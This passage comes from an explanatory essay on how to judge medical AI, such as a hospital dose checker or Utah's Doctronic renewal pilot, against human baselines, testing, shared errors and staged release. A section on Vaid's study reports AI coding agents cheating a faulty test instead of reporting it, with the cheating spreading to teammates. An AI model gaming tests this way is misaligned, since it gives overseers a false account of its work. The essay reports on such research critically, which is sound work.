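An AI can also give different answers to the same case. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each averaged only 86%.

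Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would manage that only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

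If the AI always misses the same 4% of prescriptions, pharmacists can learn which kinds to check themselves. If it misses a different 4% each time, running it twice and checking any disagreements would catch many of the errors. The hospital should run the test cases several times to find out which it does. Repeated runs on the same prescription aren't independent, so the confidence interval shouldn't treat six runs on 500 prescriptions as 3,000 separate cases. Kelly and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling whole families of questions.

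The hospital should test the AI against the pass mark in the same way the ward will use it. If the ward will run it once on each prescription, the single-run error rate is the relevant one. Requiring consistency is appropriate if one failure would spoil a longer series of tasks, or if staff will rely on the AI to treat similar patients alike.

#### Should people face the same rule?

*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models. Four people answered the original question in each family once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their errors also cluster, but nobody tested them repeatedly.

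The selection of questions makes the comparison even harder. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development and at least three of the four people had answered correctly. People averaged 80.3% before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard.

Skilled people are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research in which graders gave different marks when they graded the same work again. It also cites a study of British clinical examinations in which examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

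If the hospital wants to claim that the AI is as consistent as its pharmacists, it should judge both by the same rule. It can measure the pharmacists' consistency with the unannounced repeats described earlier. The hospital may still demand more consistency from the AI than from people, but it should then justify that requirement by what the ward needs and not present it as a human standard.

### Leaked cases and lucky versions

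All these calculations assume that the AI has not seen the test cases. Suppose a fifth of the test prescriptions were in its training data with their answers, so it gets all of those right, and it errs in 6% of the rest. Its apparent error rate is 4.8%, which would meet a mark of 5%. Testing it on more cases from the same source would not correct this figure, but would make the hospital more confident in it.

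*Humanity's First Exam* reduces this risk by publishing 112 of its questions and keeping the other 432 private. The hospital can test the AI on its own prescriptions written after the model's training ended, and make sure the vendor can't keep copies. If the AI does much better on published cases than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen some of the published cases before.

Test cases can also contain clues to the correct answers. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), such clues accounted for a good part of the models' apparent skill at detecting heart disease. The effect was about ten times the researchers' non-inferiority margin, which they had set below any difference likely to matter. A note such as "dose corrected after pharmacist's call" could similarly help a dose checker, so testers should show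 it only what was in the record before anyone checked the prescription.

Vendors can also make an AI look better by testing many versions and reporting the best. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 4%, and tests them all on 500 prescriptions. If their results are independent, the best will probably show an error rate of about 2.4%, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will appear to meet the 3% mark. Versions tested on the same cases tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Even with confidence bounds, if all 20 versions were exactly at the mark, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰).

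The vendor should therefore choose one version, with its settings and instructions, before the hospital tests it on new cases. If the hospital wants to test all 20 versions, it can keep the overall risk of a false pass at 2.5% by allowing each version a risk of 0.125%. Repeated attempts also add to the overall risk, so if a vendor fails, adjusts the system and returns, the hospital should test it on new prescriptions and report how many times the vendor has tried.

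## Check where the comparison with people misleads about risk

If the AI passes, the hospital knows that it has a lower error rate than the pharmacists. But the number of patients harmed also depends on how many prescriptions the AI checks, whether its errors cluster, which patients they affect and whether anyone catches them. A person and an AI with the same error rate can differ in all these ways, and the hospital can check most of them before it relies on the result.

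### More use can mean more errors

Pharmacists who check 100,000 prescriptions a year and err on 6% of them make 6,000 errors. An AI that errs on 3% but checks 400,000 makes 12,000.

Software is cheap enough to use widely, and wider use means more errors at the same error rate. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model's advice cost about four US cents per patient (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Use can also grow after the decision to deploy. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars, almost its whole American fleet (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). By the end of November the fleet had reached 4,488 cars, based on the number in another recall (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). If each car drives as far as before, the same crash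 rate now produces about 15% more crashes.

More errors do not always mean more harm. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's 400,000 prescriptions are dangerous, that 300,000 of the total used to reach the ward unchecked, and that each checker has the same error rate on dangerous prescriptions as on safe ones.

| | Pharmacists check 100,000, nobody checks 300,000 | AI checks all 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
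| Errors by the checker | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| False alarms | 5,940 | 11,880 |
| Dangerous doses that get through | 3,060 | 120 |

The AI makes twice as many errors, but far fewer dangerous doses get through. The result would be worse if the extra cases existed only because the AI was cheap, as when people take self-driving taxis instead of trains.

The hospital should therefore forecast the AI's workload and divide it into cases that people now handle, cases that nobody handles and cases that would not otherwise exist. It can then compare the total harm in each group, using its severity weights, and repeat the calculation if use exceeds the forecast.

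### Two checkers can make the same mistake

If two pharmacists each miss 10% of dangerous doses, and their errors are independent, both will miss 1%. Two copies of one AI model may both miss the same 10%, in which case the second copy adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checkers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

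both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checkers that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus ρ times 9%. Gorbett and colleagues estimated ρ for pairs drawn from 15 models that judged whether statements were true, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The table applies their averages to the hospital's example.

| Two checkers that each miss 10% | ρ | Both miss |
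|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Copies that always give the same answer | 1 | 10% |

Buying the second checker from a different company does not help much. In the study with one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more, so a hospital should prefer an accurate second checker to one that just comes from a different company.

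Other measurements also show that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

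Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the reference answers, since a wrong reference answer makes every model that answers correctly appear to make the same error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 17 mathematics problems out of 330 that all 67 models got wrong, more than twice the number predicted from correlations between pairs of models. These problems may be very hard, but their reference answers are worth rechecking too.

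People also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and converted the overlap in their errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The panel of nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Ten human annotators were worth an estimated 4 to 5.8 votes, but Kohli had to treat the annotators as interchangeable and used the majority human answer as the reference. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' errors in forecasting world events, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

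None of these tasks is much like checking doses, so the hospital should measure how often its own checkers' errors overlap. It should give both checkers the same prescriptions and count the dangerous doses that both miss, instead of multiplying their error rates. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that needs no reference answers. The hospital would ask each AI, separately, whether a dose is above the safe maximum and whether it is at or below it. If both AIs say yes to both questions, they have certainly shared an error. The check misses cases where both AIs are wrong but consistent, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

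### One fault in the whole fleet

Shared errors can also happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's prescriptions are dangerous each year. Pharmacists who miss 6% of them let 60 through, spread over the year, while an AI that misses 4% lets 40 through. If a faulty update stopped the AI from flagging anything for one week, it would let about 19 through that week and 58 over the year. Its advantage over the pharmacists would almost disappear, and during the faulty week it would let through about as many dangerous prescriptions every two days as the pharmacists do in a month.

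A single software fault can affect thousands of self-driving cars at once, whereas thousands of human drivers don't develop the same bad habit overnight. Waymo issued a recall in June after its cars had driven into closed highway construction zones at least 13 times. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to the federal road safety regulator, every recalled car had the same fault.

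A company can repair every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo tried this by recalling 3,067 vehicles after its cars passed stopped school buses (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*), but the violations continued. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the new software on every car. The repair may still have helped, since a larger fleet and closer scrutiny would both produce more reports. But repairing every car at once is an advantage only if the repair works, and Waymo's November recall again concerned closed freeway lanes.

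The hospital can keep a set of cases that includes every known failure and rerun it after each update. It can also add a few invented overdoses to the AI's work each day, so that someone notices within hours if the AI stops raising alarms.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Testing an AI alone can also give the wrong error rate for one that works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault.

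Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the team's record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

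A tester who ran the agents one at a time would have reported the 7% correctly but badly misjudged how the team would behave. It is less clear how far this applies elsewhere, because Vaid used only programming tasks, planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and used a test that no honest solution could pass. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always persist, as none of the agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

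People might also have copied their teammates, but Vaid did not test any. Junior pharmacists, for example, may start to skip a check after seeing a senior colleague skip it. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

If the dose checker can read earlier decisions, the hospital should add some wrongly approved overdoses to a test copy of the records and see whether the AI's error rate rises. If it does, the AI should make its decisions without seeing earlier ones.

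### Errors that colleagues don't catch

Pharmacists know roughly where their colleagues make mistakes, such as with similarly named drugs or at the end of a long shift, but an AI may fail on cases that nobody thinks to recheck. In Elangovan and colleagues' chest X-ray study, for example, the models often misread images on which five radiologists had all agreed.

An AI's wrong answer can also come with convincing support. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected but 23 right ones abandoned.

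Physicians who were right at first and then got wrong advice from the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The samples are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, a hospital that asks its AI to cite a dosing handbook should find out whether pharmacists can tell when the handbook doesn't support the answer.

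Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Real products should err less often, though this might make people trust them even more.

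Effects of this size would undo most of the benefit of a second check. If an AI errs on 4% of prescriptions and a pharmacist independently errs on 6%, both will be wrong on 0.24%. If the pharmacist sees the AI's answer first and is also wrong on 54.5% of the prescriptions it gets wrong, as the very experienced radiologists were with their cases, both will be wrong on 2.2%, about nine times as many.

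Not every study finds that doctors follow an AI so readily. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

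Different errors also make a second check worth having, as when a human and an AI together found more cancers than two human readers in the British breast-screening study. If an AI made exactly the same mistakes as the pharmacists, pairing them would gain nothing. Spiro found some similarity between human and AI errors in forecasting, where the models' biases across subjects closely matched those of people before ChatGPT, although the comparison covered only five subjects.

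The hospital can measure the result directly by mixing some of the AI's real errors into a normal day's work and counting how many the pharmacists catch. It should also try having pharmacists record their own view before they see the AI's. This takes longer, but it keeps the two checks closer to independent.

### Good test results, poor results in use

A test usually gives the AI a complete and clearly written case. In actual use, a person has to decide what to tell the AI and what to do with its answer.

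Members of the public often struggle to ask well-informed questions. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, 300 people each asked one of three language models about medical screening, and many got poor answers. The quality of the answers depended on how well informed the question was. Brief advice on how to ask improved the answers, but they still fell short of the standards for health information.

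Patients' beliefs about their illness can also mislead an AI. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared six models on 1,273 medical exam cases, presented either as written questions or as conversations with simulated patients. Each model's accuracy differed by no more than 6 percentage points between the two forms, but it fell markedly when the simulated patients showed cognitive biases. Real patients may be more or less biased than the simulated ones, but an exam score doesn't account for patients' biases at all.

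Professionals don't always gain from a capable AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In another trial, of 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in the 92-physician trial or in a later one.

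*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students with a language model got the diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Students probably had more to gain than qualified doctors, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one group of users will hold for another.

The Kenyan trial is the most useful of these studies because Agweyu and colleagues tracked patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without AI advice, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice accompanying the AI's most serious alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjusting for differences between clinicians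 and clinics, the researchers estimated that the AI's effect was between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients.

The advice may have made little difference partly because clinicians often didn't take it. They followed it fully in 19.5% of the reviewed cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 28.4% of cases. The AI did improve the clinicians' notes and treatment plans, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit to patients.

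A hospital that tested only the AI's advice would therefore have expected too much from the AI. The hospital should measure errors in the dose checker's alerts and also errors in the final prescription, with the real staff, software and workload.

### An average can hide who is harmed

Suppose pharmacists make errors on 5% of prescriptions for both adults and children. The AI makes errors on 3% of prescriptions for adults but 14% of those for children, who account for a tenth of prescriptions. Its overall error rate is 4.1% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 14%), which is lower than the pharmacists' rate even though it makes nearly three times as many errors as they do on children's prescriptions.

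A small test could easily miss this. Of 300 prescriptions, about 30 would be for children, and the AI would get about four of those wrong. The 95% confidence interval for children would run from about 4% to 31%, which includes the pharmacists' 5%. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which groups matter and test enough cases from each. If the AI does badly only for children, the hospital could keep the pharmacists for them and use the AI for adults.

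Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the earlier example of patients who each take eight drugs, independent errors on 4% of prescriptions affect about 28% of patients. If the AI instead always misreads the records of patients with a certain condition, 4% of patients could have all eight prescriptions checked wrongly at every admission.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Human recruiters would also tend to reject the weakest applicants, so the study doesn't show how many people the models excluded unfairly. But an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can usually try another, and that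 helps less if every firm's software makes the same mistake.

On the roads, the people at risk from an AI may not be the ones who chose to use it. In September 2025 the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), responding to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, warned that overall comparisons with human drivers could mask important differences. It also wanted regulators to ask pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders about their experience. If people stop walking or cycling because they fear self-driving cars, the casualty figures could improve despite the real loss to those people.

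### Someone looking for failures

An error rate measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often an AI will fail when someone is trying to make it fail, because that person chooses the cases.

Suppose a hospital employee writes false prescriptions to steal morphine. If the AI wrongly approves one such prescription in 1,000, the employee would need about 700 attempts, changing the wording each time, for a 50% chance of getting one approved. A program could make that many attempts in minutes, and the wording that worked might work again the next day, or at every other hospital with the same software.

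People are easy to deceive too, and pharmacists sometimes accept forged prescriptions. But a thief can't practise on a copy of the pharmacist, and the real one would probably become suspicious long before the seven-hundredth attempt. The hospital can protect the AI in a similar way by limiting attempts, recording them all and alerting someone to repeated refusals. The danger also depends on who can reach the system and what they would gain by deceiving it. A checker that only hospital staff can use is less at risk than a chatbot open to anyone.

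Testing more ordinary prescriptions won't measure this risk. The hospital should instead pay skilled people to attack the system for a fixed time, with the access a real attacker would have. They should report how long the first success took, how often the same method worked again and whether anyone noticed. The hospital could run a smaller version on its present arrangements by sending the pharmacists some false prescriptions, with the managers' approval. A failed attack shows only that those testers didn't succeed in the time they had.

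### When beating experts is an alarm

Outscoring experts is a good result for a dose checker, but a developer has reason to worry if its general-purpose model outscores experts on a test of skills for making biological weapons, because the model might give those skills to people who lack them.

This reverses the burden of proof. Suppose experts average 60% on a test of 100 questions and the model gets 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 65%. The developer couldn't claim that the model matches the experts at a useful skill. It also couldn't claim that the model falls short of them at a dangerous skill, because the interval extends above 60%. To reassure people about a dangerous skill, the developer needs the top of the interval to be below the level that would cause alarm.

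Faults in the human baseline also have the opposite effect when the test is for a dangerous ability. Testing experts without their usual tools lowers the baseline, which makes a dose checker look too good but causes a weapons test to flag a model as dangerous earlier. Comparing the model with the single best expert makes that happen later.

Even an accurate expert baseline may be too high, because a model that knows less than a virologist could still help a novice a great deal. However, a model that answers written questions better than experts may not be able to guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. A high score is a reason to investigate and add safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the model could help someone build a weapon. A human uplift study tests the risk more directly by measuring how much better people do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine.

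McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. They also want developers to report how hard the testers tried to get good answers, since a low score may reflect poor instructions instead of a lack of ability. If the developer tests the model only with its safeguards on, the model may seem less dangerous than it would be once someone got around them.

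### Compare the whole arrangement

The checks so far all concern what surrounds the AI, so the fairest comparison is between two complete ways of doing the work. Suppose pharmacists miss 6% of dangerous doses and nurses catch half of those, so 3% reach patients. The AI misses only 4%, but nurses who trust the computer look less carefully and catch only a quarter of its misses. Then 3% of dangerous doses still reach patients (4% × 0.75), even though the AI misses fewer than the pharmacists do.

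For each arrangement, the hospital can list the steps between a wrong prescription and an injured patient, and estimate how often each step stops the error. The list should include what happens after a patient receives the wrong dose. Staff may start treatment sooner if they can quickly reach the person who approved the dose than if they have to work out why a program raised no alarm.

The comparison should also cover accountability. A pharmacist who makes a serious error may have to explain it to a professional regulator, and the hospital can retrain or suspend them. After an AI's error, the hospital, the vendor and the supervising pharmacist may each blame the others. RoSPA proposes that operators of self-driving cars make named people or departments responsible for investigating incidents and near misses, and publish the findings. A hospital could include similar duties in its contract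 and specify who will compensate patients. These arrangements affect whether the same error happens again, even though they don't change the AI's error rate.

### The cost of waiting

All these checks take time, and people keep making mistakes in the meantime. Isaac Ben-Israel argues in The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the alternative to AI is usually a person, who may be tired or distracted and may hide errors. Society accepted cars even though they kill people, and worked to make them safer. On this view, demanding proof that an AI will never cause harm amounts to demanding that nobody build it.

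This is a good argument against requiring perfection. It is a weaker argument against checking for shared faults or harm to children, because these checks test whether the AI really is better than the people it would replace. Ben-Israel also favours limiting what AI systems can access, monitoring them and deciding who is responsible when they fail.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. In all 500 futures, the earlier introduction saved more lives in the long run.

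The result depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If small test fleets alone could have made the cars nearly perfect by 2035, a regulator could have approved them then instead of in 2040, and fewer people would have died because of the wait. The model also leaves out the public's reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

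The hospital can make a similar calculation. If pharmacists let through 60 dangerous doses a year and the AI would let through 40, delaying the AI for six more months of testing will let through about ten extra dangerous doses. The delay is worthwhile if the tests prevent a week-long failure like the one described above, which would let through about 18 more than usual, but not if they only give a slightly more precise error rate that wouldn't change the hospital's decision.

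## Release in stages and revise the mark

The AI's 12 errors in 500 cases did not show that it met the hospital's 3% mark. The hospital could test it on thousands more prescriptions, or start using it where pharmacists will catch and count its mistakes. Supervised use can also show things that no test can, such as whether nurses stop checking doses once a computer has approved them. But the hospital has to decide beforehand what the AI may do at each stage, and which results would allow the next stage or stop the release.

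### Limits, reviews and stopping rules

The hospital might begin with adults on two wards and leave out drugs such as morphine, for which a single missed overdose can kill. At first, a pharmacist would check every prescription before seeing the AI's verdict. Later, the AI would clear routine prescriptions by itself, and pharmacists would check all of them the same day. If that went well, they would check only a sample.

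Random samples reveal common errors sooner than rare ones. Suppose the AI clears 8,000 prescriptions a month, pharmacists recheck a random 400 of them, and the hospital pauses the AI if they find 20 or more errors. If the AI's error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the hospital has an 83% chance of pausing it within a month. But if the AI clears one tenfold overdose a month, the 5% sample will include one only every 20 months on average. The hospital should therefore recheck every prescription for the most dangerous drugs and sample the rest.

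Even if the AI's error rate stays at 3%, this rule has about a one in five chance of pausing the AI at least once in a given year. That is tolerable if a pause means pharmacists take over for a few days while someone investigates. Permanent withdrawal should require stronger evidence.

The rule for advancing should specify how many cases the hospital will count. If the managers check the results every week and advance the AI as soon as the results look good, a poor system gets a new chance to pass each week. Because nobody can foresee every danger, the managers should be free to stop the AI sooner than the rules require, but they should not be free to advance it sooner.

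### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI from Doctronic handle prescription renewals, a task the law reserves for licensed professionals. The patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The AI then either recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the request to a doctor. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled drugs.

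The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three phases. Despite its title, it is the contract both sides signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
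| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract requires doctors to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients across all drugs. Some accounts, such as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, say that doctors will review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would have required at least 2,250 reviews. The list covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so Phase 1 averages little more than one patient per drug. Some of these drugs are blood thinners. If ten of the 250 patients took one and the AI made no mistakes with them, its true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

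The contract lists "benchmarks", including how often doctors agree with the AI and what share of requests the AI approves, but it sets no target for either, even as a condition for advancing the pilot. (A higher approval rate isn't necessarily safer.) In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before Phase 2, again without a number. The state can cancel the pilot at any time and for any reason, but without a number outsiders can't tell when it should.

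#### The earlier figure of 99.2%

Doctronic's application cited a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%.

The study is weak evidence about renewals. Someone with a new sore throat needs a diagnosis, while someone renewing a blood pressure drug may need a doctor to notice that their kidneys are failing. The study was a reason to run a pilot, but it doesn't justify keeping the pilot short.

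#### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. These figures give the following results per 100 requests.

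| | Doctor would renew | Doctor saw a reason not to renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The AI and the doctor agreed on about 85 requests in 100. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctors on 74. Doctors saw a reason to hold back about 26 requests, and the AI would have renewed a quarter of those. An AI could therefore agree with doctors 91% of the time and still miss one in four of the cases that the review is meant to catch.

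Those misses may not have been dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious incident, though none would be likely while doctors approved every renewal first.

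When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two approved. By that measure, the AI missed about a tenth of the cases that needed attention instead of a quarter. But second doctors apparently reviewed only disagreements, which could only raise the AI's score. They should also have rechecked some of the renewals that the first doctor approved. If the state had required 95% agreement, Doctronic would have failed with one reviewer and passed with two, so a rule for advancing has to specify whose agreement counts.

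#### What agreement with the developer's doctors can show

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may have been reluctant to find fault with its product. Independent doctors would remove that problem, but they could still miss errors if they judged renewals, as these reviewers did, from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new heart drug, the doctor could approve the renewal without knowing about it.

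The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but it would also be true if the reviewers and the AI all overlooked the same things. Better evidence would come from independent doctors who had the patient's full record and decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. Someone should also follow the patients until their supply runs out.

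The pilot has no measured human baseline either, and the two sides assume different ones. Doctronic's application says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, whereas the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) says that each refill requires a fresh assessment. An AI could match the common practice Doctronic describes and still fall well short of the careful practice the board describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also looked to common practice when it considered whether the AI needs access to patients' health records, basing the decision on what information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription.

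#### The dispute and what followed

Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Its chair told the Associated Press that members had learned of the pilot from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

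Some of the criticism had an effect. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that in March the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state has since published results and begun an independent evaluation. Its slides also list clearer liability terms, stricter requirements on health records and the removal of one drug.

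Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. Both could be right, because the state may amend the plan in writing. But a tenfold cut in reviews would need a public explanation.

The five-month figures appear to be the latest published. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Utah therefore added companies before it had published results for any Doctronic renewals that reached a pharmacy without a doctor's approval.

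### Licensing AI as if it were a clinician

Utah's phases resemble medical training, in which new doctors work under supervision before they practise alone. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) proposed licensing clinical AI in a similar way. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a version for AI that works largely unsupervised. Their proposal is the source of the median-score rule discussed earlier. The FDA's discussion paper cites such proposals and adopts their sequence of steps. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarised both proposals, and the table draws on those summaries.

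| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | FDA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patients | National "board exams" for AI | Doctors' licensing exams | Benchmark tests outside the clinic |
| Early use | "Residency" in accredited centres | Supervised work with a set number of patients | Clinical confirmation |
| Afterwards | Yearly retests and a public list of disciplined models | A licence that lasts one or two years | Monitoring in proportion to risk |

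The FDA would still be approving a product rather than licensing a practitioner, and it says in Eglovitch's report that it would adapt the approach to the law and technology of medical devices. According to Covington, the agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for robust monitoring afterwards. That trade is reasonable when errors show up quickly and doctors can reverse them. It is much worse for a blood thinner, because a wrongly renewed prescription might cause a stroke months later that is recorded at another hospital.

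None of the three gives a pass mark for the supervised stage. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI should show "adequate performance", which is no easier to check than Utah's "consistent safety". A standard-setting panel could set that mark.

#### Why software is a strange trainee

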